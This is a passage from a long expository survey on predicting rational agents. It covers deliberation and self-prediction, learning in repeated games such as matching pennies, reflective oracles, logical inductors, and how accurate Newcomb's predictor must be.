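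Arntzenius admits that his view is odd, because it evaluates Johnny's confidence in his acts and not the acts themselves. A predictor also can't work out from Johnny's final 10% confidence in pushing the button whether he will push it. The predictor would also need to know how Johnny gets from this state of mind to an act, which Arntzenius's theory doesn't specify.

An equilibrium exists under mild conditions. Arntzenius assumes that there are finitely many acts and situations, and that a small change in the agent's beliefs never makes the updated beliefs jump. Brouwer's theorem, which also guarantees a correct public forecast of prices or votes, then guarantees an equilibrium. But the agent may never reach it, as the endless swings between 0.9 and 0.2 show.

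There may also be several equilibria. Suppose a friend, rather than Death, waits in the city where she predicts the agent will go, and meeting her is worth 10. Going to Damascus still reduces the value by 1. Aleppo is now worth $10q$ and Damascus $9 - 10q$, which are equal at $q = 0.45$. An agent that starts at 0.46 becomes more and more confident of Aleppo and goes there, while one that starts at 0.44 ends up in Damascus. To predict an agent that starts near 0.45, the friend therefore has to measure its initial confidence very precisely.

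To deal with such cases, Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent is always in the best equilibrium it could be in, so there is no process of deliberation to follow. On this view, the agent should go to Aleppo, where meeting the friend costs nothing. But the friend has to predict the actual agent, and if it starts at 0.44 and changes its mind in small steps, she should wait in Damascus.

Not everyone accepts that an agent must avoid decisions it will regret. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent is sure it will perform it. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings (1986)* defends one choice in a version of Death in Damascus as rational even though it isn't ratifiable.

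Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, uses a method similar to Arntzenius's but disagrees with him about the significance of regret. He argues that examples like Johnny's misapply causal decision theory by making the agent commit before it has processed all its information about what its acts would cause. On this view, 8.9 is only a provisional estimate, because Johnny hasn't yet considered what he can learn about himself from his inclination to push. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that Arntzenius's solution relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility in many of these cases, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's solution.

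These critics disagree about how an agent *should* deliberate, but a predictor doesn't need to settle that question if it knows how the agent does deliberate.

### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

All these calculations assume that the agent has some degree of confidence about what it will choose. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi reject this assumption, and their view is known as the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak version from a strong one. On the weak version, an agent that is still choosing can't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, it can't give them any probabilities at all.

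If the strong version is right, an agent can't use its own leaning as evidence about the forecast, because it has no $q$ to start from. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts that this threatens Newcomb's problem as well. Suppose an agent thinks that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to take one box do so, and that 10% of the others do. If $x$ is its confidence that the predictor expected one box, its confidence that it will take one box must be

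$$0.9x + 0.1(1-x).$$

An agent that is 30% confident that the predictor expected one box must therefore be 34% confident that it will take one. Levi holds that the agent can't be 34% confident of this while it is deliberating, so it can't hold both the 30% confidence and this opinion of the predictor's accuracy. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem.

Hájek argues, in the opposite direction, that a causal decision theorist needs an opinion about where Death is, or what is in the box, to evaluate its options. If that opinion is tied to an opinion about its own choice, it needs an opinion about its choice too. This conclusion seems better, because it would be strange if a man who fears Death could have no view about where Death is until he stopped thinking about where to go.

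### The argument from betting

Spohn and Levi both argue from a common way of measuring confidence. If Ruth would pay at most $90 for a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her *betting rate* for rain is 90/200, so she is 45% confident that it will rain.

Spohn argues that this method doesn't work for a person's own acts. To adapt Rabinowicz's example, suppose that having the fish instead of the soup is worth $4 to Ruth. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders the soup. She would gain $5, so she buys the bet and orders the soup. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, she would gain only $2, so she declines it and has the fish. Both bets cost two-thirds of what they pay, so if she had a fixed betting rate, she would treat them alike. Spohn concludes that she has no probability for ordering the soup, because her choice depends on the gain and not the odds.

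Rabinowicz replies that this assumes Ruth is certain to order the soup if she buys the bet. If she thinks she might order the fish out of habit and lose her $10, whether she should buy the bet depends on how likely she thinks that is.

He also considers a version of the argument that doesn't assume certainty. The offer of a bet makes Ruth more likely to order the soup, so her attitude to the bet can't measure how likely she was to order it before the offer. But the same is true of bets on what she will order next week, and Levi accepts that people can have probabilities for their future choices.

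Levi has a different betting argument:

1. An agent prefers act $a$ to act $b$, and someone offers it a bet that pays $S$ if it does $a$.
2. It can buy the bet and do $a$, so it should be willing to pay any price up to $S$. Its betting rate for $a$ is therefore 1.
3. If betting rates measure confidence, it is certain that it will do $a$.
4. An act that the agent is certain it won't perform isn't an option for it, so $b$ is not an option.
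5. Every option it has left is rational, so the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

Levi thinks these principles must sometimes rule something out, so he concludes that the agent shouldn't have probabilities for its options. He says these probabilities would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, but not that having them would be contradictory.

Rabinowicz objects to the second step. The agent is willing to buy the bet *and* do $a$, but that doesn't imply it is willing to buy the bet considered on its own. He compares this to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but not to accelerate if she might stay in her lane. Levi replies that buying the bet and doing $a$ is a single option under the agent's control, so choosing it leaves no doubt that the agent will do $a$. An agent that does doubt this, he says, isn't deliberating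 about whether to do $a$.

Even if Levi is right about that, the third step is doubtful, because a bet can change the confidence it is supposed to measure. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying. But he still has an opinion about whether he will sleep when there is no bet. The betting arguments give us good reason not to use bets to measure people's confidence in their own acts, but they don't show that people have no such confidence.

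Hájek also points out that an agent can be sure it will choose rationally without knowing what it will choose, since it may be deliberating to find out which act is rational. Until it has worked this out, the other acts remain real possibilities for it.

### The argument from freedom

Some philosophers think that people can't predict a choice while treating it as free. The idea goes back to Kant, who held that we can see an action either as a natural event with causes or from the standpoint of freedom. Hájek discusses a version that Jennie Louise considered in 2009. In this version, someone who deliberates assumes she is an agent, while someone who predicts her own choice assumes she is merely an object pushed around by outside causes.

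He replies that this would make it just as wrong for other people to predict her. Ruth's friend can be 80% confident that Ruth will order the fish without doubting that Ruth is free to order something else. Ruth knows everything her friend knows about her past orders, and she may also notice a slight inclination towards the soup that nobody else can detect. Since she has the most evidence, it would be odd if she were the only one who couldn't have an opinion about what she will order.

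Another worry is that agents who assign probabilities to their own acts might treat being likely to do something as a reason to do it. Joyce replied in 2002 that such reasoning is always fallacious, but that preventing it doesn't require banning these probabilities. An act's expected utility depends only on what would happen if the agent performed it, not on how likely the agent is to perform it. In Death in Damascus, $q$ affects the calculation only because it is evidence about where Death is.

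Katia Vavova agrees that Hájek has found the faults in some of these arguments, but in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) she says that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. She also says that a deep puzzle about deliberation and prediction remains.

The weak version is better supported, because an agent that is certain of its own choice can have trouble evaluating the alternatives. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that wants only money and can take either $5 or $10. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

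They also describe a program that can fail in a worse way. It looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to more money than taking $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Consider the sentence "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0." If the program can prove this sentence, it takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it follows that the sentence is provable. Given enough time, the program finds this proof and takes the $5.

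An outside predictor doesn't have this problem, because it can run the program, see that it takes the $5, and still know that $10 was available.

### A rebel who predicts himself

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell discusses a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy and a counterpredictive agent named Bob, who, like the two-light box, tries to defy any prediction he sees. The machine is just as accurate about Bob as long as he doesn't see its prediction. Askell concludes that even full information may not always be enough to predict a free agent, though she doubts that this should worry us much.

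Bob can also be his own predictor. Suppose he is good at predicting his own actions and wants to do the opposite of whatever he finally predicts. Because he enjoys defying predictions, he has a reason to take them into account, so he doesn't commit the fallacy that Joyce warned about. He then either predicts himself wrongly or fails to do what he wants. Askell allows that Bob might never manage to defy his own prediction, if he can't help forming an accurate one between making up his mind and acting.

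Someone else may be able to predict Bob's choice even when he can't. Suppose he is wondering whether to go to a party, and his way of estimating his own behaviour always leaves him 80% confident that he will go. He then stays at home, so his estimate was badly wrong. If he corrected it to 20%, he would go. But a friend who knows how Bob makes his estimate, and knows that he will act on the first one, can predict with certainty that he will stay at home. Her prediction, unlike his own, can't affect his decision unless she tells him.

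## Forecasting agents that learn about one another

Suppose Bob and the friend who predicts him play a game against each other every day. He can't read her forecasts, but he can watch her moves, which depend on what she expects him to do. Each is now both predictor and agent and learns about the other's forecasts from the other's moves.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails and show their coins at the same moment. Alice wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins a dollar from her if they differ. Holmes and Moriarty played much the same game when each chose a railway station.

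Suppose Bob plays heads more often than tails. Once Alice notices, she plays heads every time and wins most rounds. Bob then has a reason to switch to tails, and when he does, her forecast stops working. The only pair of strategies that neither has a reason to change is for both to toss a fair coin every round. Neither can then predict how the other's coin will land, but each can know the probabilities exactly. Economists who study learning in games usually count knowing these probabilities as successful prediction, although it falls far short of perfect prediction.

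Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, imagine that the first ten rounds went like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | H | T | T | H | H | H | T | H | T | H |
| Bob | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H | T | H |

Bob has alternated throughout, and Alice has matched him in each of the last five rounds. She expects tails next, so she will play tails. But if Bob is also good at predicting, he foresees this and plays heads, and her forecast fails. Any forecast that makes one of them sure what to play fails in the same way. So both can predict well only if at least one of them is about to choose at random and the other knows the probabilities.

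### A grain of truth

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible record of past rounds. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. They proved that the players' forecasts become accurate in the long run if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use. It is enough for each player to give the other's actual strategy some probability, however small, a condition economists call a *grain of truth*. If the players also choose best replies to their forecasts, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

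A short calculation shows why a grain is enough for forecasting the next move. Let $w$ be the probability that Alice initially gives to Bob's real strategy. For any run of moves $h$ that Bob makes, let $P(h)$ be the probability of those moves under his real strategy, and let $M(h)$ be their probability according to Alice's forecasts. Her forecasts are a weighted average over all the strategies she considers, and his real strategy has weight $w$ in that average. So

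$$M(h) \geq w\,P(h), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \log_2 \frac{P(h)}{M(h)} \leq \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

The logarithm of $P(h)/M(h)$ is a running total, in bits, of how much worse Alice's forecasts have done than those of someone who knew Bob's strategy. If $w$ is one in a thousand, this total can never exceed 10 bits. Each time Alice gives a 50% chance to a move that Bob was certain to make, she adds one bit to the total. So if Bob's strategy involves no chance, she can make that mistake at most nine times, however long they play.

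### Beliefs that leave out the other player's strategy

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not show how players would come to have beliefs that contain a grain of truth. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, the beliefs of rational players lack a grain of truth if they are suitably diverse, because each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

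Alice can't avoid this by preparing for every possible strategy. Nachbar points out that the diagonal argument works against any forecasting rule. If Bob always plays a side that her rule gives a probability of 50% or less, her probability for his move is wrong by at least a half in every round. So she can't learn to predict every strategy, and it matters a great deal whether the ones she can't predict include those a rational Bob would use.

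In Nachbar's example, Alice and Bob each consider three strategies that the other might be using: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin every round. Suppose they start by giving each of these a probability of one third. If Bob really does always play heads, Alice learns this quickly:

| Heads seen so far | Alice's confidence in "always heads" | Her forecast of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
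| 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.944 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

Alice can also learn to predict the other two strategies. But if she is rational, she acts on what she learns. One of her best plans is to play anything in the first round and then keep repeating Bob's first move. Similarly, Bob can keep playing the opposite of Alice's first move. Neither plan is among the three strategies the other player considers possible.

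Suppose they follow these plans and both open with heads. From then on, Alice always plays heads and Bob always plays tails, so he wins every round because he has learned to predict her. But she has seen one head followed by tails, which rules out both "always heads" and "always tails", so she is certain that he is tossing a coin. She will still forecast a 50% chance of heads after a thousand tails in a row. If their opening moves differ, Alice wins every later round and Bob thinks she is tossing a coin.

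Adding these plans to the list doesn't help. If Alice's strategy involves no chance, Bob could beat it every round by working out what it will play and playing the opposite. If Alice could learn to predict Bob's strategy, she would see that she was losing and change what she did, so her original strategy wouldn't have been her best plan. A strategy without chance can therefore be her best plan only if she can't learn to predict the strategy that beats it. But the two strategies are almost the same program, with heads and tails swapped at the end, so it's hard to see why one should be a natural choice for Alice while the other is ruled out for Bob.

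Nachbar makes this precise with a condition he calls *neutrality*. Roughly, a set of strategies is neutral if membership depends on the same criteria for both players, whatever the payoffs, and if the set includes trivial variants of its members. For every member that randomizes, the set must also contain a non-random strategy that only makes moves the random one might have made. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no neutral set lets both players, whatever their beliefs, learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find a best reply within it. The same is true of any repeated game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than the alternatives), provided the players care little enough about the future.

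Alice could learn to predict any strategy that a computer program can follow by giving every such program some probability, but then no program could calculate her best reply. Even the set of all these strategies is therefore too small to include that reply.

Alice and Bob could toss fair coins, and they would then predict each other correctly. But in Nachbar's example, tossing a coin every round is Alice's best plan only if she gives no probability to Bob always playing heads or always playing tails. Otherwise, she should watch for a pattern and exploit it. The players would therefore have to start with the beliefs they were supposed to learn.

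Nachbar claims only that cautious beliefs don't guarantee success. His *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) extended the impossibility result to a wider range of conditions. Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) replies that for play to approach equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only *optimal* play, not every strategy in the set. Norman shows that this is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. That makes sense because both players in a coordination game do better when they predict each other correctly, whereas in matching pennies each player has a reason to be unpredictable.

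### Players with private tastes

Foster and Young study players who, unlike Nachbar's, don't know each other's payoffs. They don't restrict the players' initial beliefs or how the players learn. In their version of the game, the winner gets a treat instead of a dollar. If both coins show heads, Bob buys Alice an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milk shake. If Alice plays heads and Bob plays tails, she buys him a Coke, and if she plays tails and he plays heads, she buys him a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes the treats.

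The proof depends on how rarely a rational player is willing to toss a coin. Bob will do so only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to him. Suppose that, in dollars, he values buying the cone at −1.02, eating the chips at 1.01, drinking the coke at 0.97 and buying the shake at −0.99. If he thinks Alice will play heads with probability $p$, his options are worth

$$\text{heads} = -1.02p + 1.01(1-p), \qquad \text{tails} = 0.97p - 0.99(1-p).$$

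These are equal only if $p = 200/399$, or about 0.50125. If Bob thinks Alice is equally likely to play either side, heads is worth half a cent more to him, so he is certain to play heads. If Alice thought he was tossing a coin, she gave heads a probability of 1/2 when it should have been 1.

Bob's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range. After ten rounds, however, there are only finitely many records that he could have seen, so there are only finitely many forecasts he could have reached. The probability that one of these is exactly the number his tastes require is zero. The same is true for Alice and for every later round, so neither of them ever randomizes, and at least one of them forecasts badly every time. Foster and Young credit Jordan with first using this kind of argument, in 1993, for players who care only about the current round. Their own theorem also covers players who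 plan ahead. It assumes that:

1. The underlying game has two players, one wins what the other loses, and every equilibrium gives every move some probability. Matching pennies is such a game.
2. Before the first round, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range of width $\lambda$. The players know how chance makes these draws, but each sees only the results for their own payoffs.
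3. Both players are perfectly rational, so they maximize their expected payoffs exactly, given their forecasts. They may discount the future at any rate.
4. They learn about each other only by watching each other's moves.

Let $p_t$ be Alice's forecast of the probability that Bob will play heads in round $t$, and let $q_t$ be the probability with which he actually intends to play it. She *learns to predict* him if her average squared error shrinks to zero as the game goes on:

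$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - q_t)^2 \to 0.$$

This allows her to make bad forecasts, as long as they become rare. The theorem is that if $\lambda$ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

In an earlier manuscript, Foster and Young wrote that someone mispredicts in almost every period. In the published version, they wrote that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", which is closer to what their definition supports. The theorem doesn't imply that every forecast is bad or that both players fail.

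Players can still mispredict each other even when they make the best possible use of the evidence. Suppose Alice knows from Bob's past play that half of the tastes he might have would lead him to play heads next and half to play tails. Her best forecast is 50%, which would be right on average over all the people Bob might be. But the actual Bob has particular tastes and will play one side for certain.

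The assumption of perfect rationality matters because it makes Bob act on a difference of half a cent. If he ignored such small differences, he could toss a fair coin, which in the example would cost him only a quarter of a cent per round. If Alice ignored them too, both could forecast 50% and be right. The fourth assumption also matters, because the theorem wouldn't apply to a predictor that could scan Bob's brain and so know his tastes.

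An outside observer may also predict play better than the players do. In *fictitious play*, a simple model of learning, each player assumes that the other will choose each move as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. In matching pennies, each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin, although typically neither ever does. Nachbar notes that in some larger games, play follows cycles that are obvious to an outside analyst but never detected by the players. Anyone who knows both players' rules and starting beliefs can predict every move by simulating the full run of play.

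### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Suppose now that Alice and Bob are computer programs and each has the other's code. If each tried to predict the other by simulating it, neither would ever finish. Giving them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, wouldn't solve this. They could then predict ordinary programs, but in general they couldn't predict each other, because each would be a program that consults the oracle.

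Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define a different device that does answer questions about programs that consult it. A program asks the oracle whether some program $M$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. Here $M$ may toss coins and may consult the same oracle, but it must eventually output 0 or 1. The oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

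- If the probability is greater than $p$, it always answers "yes".
- If the probability is less than $p$, it always answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

A contrary program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers "yes". The program then outputs 1 with probability $1-x$. If $1-x$ were greater than one half, the oracle would have to answer "yes" every time, which would make $1-x$ zero. If it were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer "no" every time, which would make $1-x$ one. So $x$ must be one half, and both the oracle's answer and the program's output are as random as a fair coin toss.

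Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. For some finite sets of questions, they also construct such an oracle from the Nash equilibrium of a specially designed game. Having values between the two extremes helps, as it does with public forecasts of prices.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts without simulating anyone. It writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

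$$\tfrac12\big(1 + \text{value of act 1} - \text{value of act 0}\big),$$

where the values are expected utilities between 0 and 1. This is more than a half exactly when act 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether $E$ outputs 1 with a probability greater than a half, and acts on the answer.

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that Alice and Bob play heads. Alice wants the coins to match, so heads is worth $b$ to her and tails $1-b$, and her program outputs 1 with probability $b$. Bob wants the coins to differ, so his program outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $b$ is above a half, the oracle makes Alice play heads, so $a=1$. Then $1-a=0$, so Bob plays tails and $b=0$, a contradiction. If $b$ is below a half, the same reasoning gives $a=0$ and then $b=1$, which is also a contradiction. So $b$ must be a half, and by a similar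 argument so must $a$. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in any such game, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium. Here, each agent knows the other's exact probabilities but cannot know which side the other's coin will show.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to give Bayesian agents a grain of truth about one another. Each agent gives some nonzero probability to every environment that a program with access to the oracle could simulate. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that a program with the same oracle can follow the agent's best strategy. These environments therefore include those that contain another such agent, so each agent has a grain of truth about the other even though they are equally powerful.

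Nachbar's theorem still holds, so this set of strategies can't be neutral. The set applies the same criteria to both players and includes trivial variants of its strategies, so it presumably fails the condition about randomness. When an agent is indifferent between two moves, the oracle determines the move, and no non-random strategy in the set can always replace that agent's strategy.

However, no ordinary program can do what the oracle does. The oracle has to distinguish a probability just above one half from one just below it, however small the difference, and no program can always do that. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that some reflective oracles, though not all, are *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, although nobody can tell in general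 how close the latest guess is. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, can be solved in this way. The solving program starts with the answer "runs forever" and changes it if the given program stops. Its final answer is always right, but while the given program is still running, nobody can tell in general whether the answer will change.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that don't know the rules of their game. They use Thompson sampling, in which each agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Their play comes close to an equilibrium in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The same methods produce an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices, which Levi thought a deliberating agent could not have.

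The requirement that all the agents consult the same oracle is hard to justify, because every equilibrium of a game has a corresponding reflective oracle. If two drivers choose which side of the road to use, for example, both keep left under one oracle and right under another. Agents that share an oracle have in effect agreed on an equilibrium before they start, and that agreement is close to what Nachbar wanted a theory of learning to explain.

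### A sentence about its own probability

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a *logical inductor*, a reasoner that can be run as an ordinary program. Every day it assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about what programs will output, and it revises them as it proves more. These probabilities serve as prices. If a sentence has a probability of 30%, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 30 cents, and the share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

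A logical inductor can sometimes predict programs it hasn't had time to run. Suppose a fast program generates an endless list of provable sentences. The probability the inductor gives to the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches 1, even if a proof would take far longer than $n$ days to find. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones. In the same way, the inductor can forecast an agent that has more computing power if the agent's choices follow a pattern the inductor can learn.

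Such a reasoner might seem to have no good forecast for a sentence about its own forecast. For each day $n$, let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "On day $n$, the reasoner gives $\chi_n$ a probability below one half". If the reasoner gives it 30%, the sentence is true, and if it gives it 70%, the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's probabilities for these sentences settle down:

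$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\chi_n) = \tfrac12.$$

The price has to approach 50 cents because traders could otherwise exploit it. If it were 40 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on each of those days and collect $1 for it. If it kept returning to 60 cents, a trader could sell on those days and never pay anything out. A trader who could buy at 49.99 cents and sell at 50.01 would still make money, but the definition doesn't allow this because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. Perdomo's guarantee for forecasts that influence people has a similar restriction.

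The same thing happens with other thresholds. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become very confident that the claim is true, your confidence should fall, and if you become fairly confident that it's false, your confidence should rise. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show, and you think it's about 80% likely that the scanner will show a probability below 80%.

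A probability of 50% for $\chi_n$ is a good forecast because no other forecast has a smaller error. If the reasoner gives the sentence a probability $x$ below one half, the sentence is true and the forecast is wrong by $1-x$, which is more than one half. If $x$ is one half or more, the sentence is false and the forecast is wrong by $x$. The error is therefore smallest when $x$ is one half. Perdomo's nearly worthless calibrated forecasts, by contrast, were far from the best available.

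The prediction still isn't perfect, because on any given day the sentence is either true or false and the reasoner doesn't know which. The theorem also describes only the long run. The known logical inductor uses its resources inefficiently and has poor guarantees on how soon its probabilities become accurate, so it could be badly wrong on any particular day. Logical induction also isn't a method for making decisions.

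Someone who knew the reasoner's exact probability on day $n$ would know whether $\chi_n$ was true. The reasoner can make the same inference from a supposed value of its own future probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer account by the same researchers, considers a sentence that is true if the reasoner will give it a probability below one half on some later day. When asked to suppose that this later probability will be exactly one half, the reasoner today gives the sentence a very low probability, which is correct because one half is not below one half. When asked to suppose only that the later probability will be extremely close to one half, it answers "roughly 0.5".

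## What the arguments imply for Newcomb's predictor

Newcomb's predictor has an easier job than players who learn from each other's moves, because it makes only one prediction and the opaque box hides that prediction from the agent. The agent may firmly believe that the predictor is good, but that belief is part of the agent's belief state, so a full run of the agent includes it.

### An automaton in a sealed box

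*Newcomb's Paradox*, an essay on the website of the physics research programme Constructor Theory, describes a version of the problem with no starlight or other outside influences. A predictor seals an automaton inside a large box, along with two small boxes, A and B. The automaton is a deterministic program that tries to get as many puppies as it can. Box B always holds one puppy. Box A holds three if the predictor expects the automaton to open only A, and one if the predictor expects it to open both. The predictor knows the automaton's starting state and the laws that govern everything inside the large box.

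The predictor runs a copy of the automaton before filling the boxes. If the copy opens only A, the original will too, and it will get three puppies. If the copy opens both boxes, the original will too, and it will get two. The automaton may think about the predictor and the copy, but the copy has already had the same thoughts, so the predictor doesn't have to run it again.

The essay argues that the automaton should open only A, because it can't know whether it is the copy whose choice determines how many puppies go in. The predictor's accuracy doesn't depend on whether this argument is right, since it would be equally accurate about a program that opened both boxes.

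### How accurate the predictor has to be

Nobody can predict a person this exactly, but Newcomb's problem doesn't require it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability $a$ about people who take one box, and equally often about people who take both. An evidential decision theorist compares their average winnings:

$$\text{one box} = 1{,}000{,}000\,a, \qquad \text{both boxes} = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-a).$$

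One box is better if $a$ is above 0.5005.

| Accuracy | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, so she values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, however accurate the predictor is. Causal and evidential decision theory therefore conflict as soon as the predictor does slightly better than a coin toss. This threshold depends on the prizes, and would be 0.55 if the prize in the opaque box were only ten times the one in the clear box.

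Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken, and notes that many philosophers discuss the problem with a 90% accurate predictor.

The predictor needs to be good at predicting both one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose 90% of people take one box and the predictor always predicts one box. It is right 90% of the time, but every opaque box contains the million, so anyone would gain by taking both. Neal also considers a predictor that is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. One-boxers then have a 20% chance of finding the million and two-boxers a 10% chance, so they average $200,000 and $101,000 respectively. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, even though someone who does so will probably leave with nothing. Neal wonders whether the theory's supporters would follow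 this advice.

High accuracy makes it easier for agents to believe that the figure applies to them. If the predictor is right about 90% of agents, an agent might think it is among the 10% the predictor gets wrong. This is much harder to believe if the predictor is right about 99.99%.

### When the predictor can't be wrong

A perfect predictor rules out two of the four outcomes, leaving with $1,001,000 and leaving with nothing. The argument for one-boxing then no longer needs to average over outcomes, because the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both.

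An infallible predictor makes the two-boxer's argument harder to state. She tells someone who has just won the million, "If you had taken both, you would have had $1,000 more." That outcome is unlikely if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time, but the rules of the problem exclude it if the predictor is infallible. She can reply that we often ask what would have happened if things had been slightly different, and that the natural way to do so here is to leave the money where it is and suppose that the predictor made a mistake. That seems a reasonable way to think about what an act would cause, but it means setting aside the predictor's infallibility for the comparison. "Newcomb's perfect predictor" (Hubin and Ross, 1985) and "Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem" (Arif Ahmed, 2015) treat the infallible predictor as a separate case.

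Another response is that a perfectly predictable agent makes its real decision before the prediction. Suppose you have to write a program that will face the boxes, and someone fills them after reading your code. One-boxers and two-boxers would both submit a program that takes one box, because the code they submit affects what goes into the boxes. On this view, a person whose brain the predictor has scanned is like the submitted program, merely carrying out an earlier decision.

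This explains why even a two-boxer might wish to be a one-boxer at the time of the scan. But like Spohn's claim that the real decision comes before the prediction, this view leaves out people who make up their minds after the scan, who can still sensibly ask what to do. The advice about the program also doesn't depend on perfect prediction, since it would be the same if the person reading the code were right only 90% of the time.

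### Whether accuracy matters at all

Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a "red herring". Let $y$ be the agent's choice and $g$ the predictor's guess. There are two ways to break down the probability of each combination:

$$P(y,g) = P(g \mid y)\,P(y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(y,g) = P(y \mid g)\,P(g).$$

They associate the first with a one-boxer called Fearful. He thinks the predictor controls how the guess depends on the choice, $P(g \mid y)$, while he controls the probabilities of his choices, $P(y)$. They associate the second with a two-boxer called Realist. He thinks the predictor controls only $P(g)$, and that he can choose with any probabilities he likes, independently of the guess.

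Wolpert and Benford prove that Fearful and Realist can't both be right if the predictor's accuracy is above one half, unless the agent is certain to make a particular choice. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is 90% accurate. The agent then takes both boxes 90% of the time when the guess is "both" but only 10% of the time when the guess is "one", so its choice isn't independent of the guess. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem mixes up two games, and that the answer is clear once someone specifies which game is meant.

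The proof is correct, but two-boxers don't need this kind of independence. Neal objects that Realist's game removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A choice can be correlated with a prediction without affecting it, so a two-boxer can accept that the predictor is 90% accurate and still deny that taking both boxes makes the money disappear.

Wolpert and Benford add that their analysis would be the same if the predictor made its "prediction" after the choice, perhaps by watching the agent. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see him, and Realist would believe that he can hide. But this change would matter a great deal to a causal decision theorist. If the predictor fills the box after watching her choose, taking one box causes the million to be there, so she should take one. Wolpert and Benford's mathematics leaves out the direction of causation,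 which is what two-boxers care about most.

### A box that might still change

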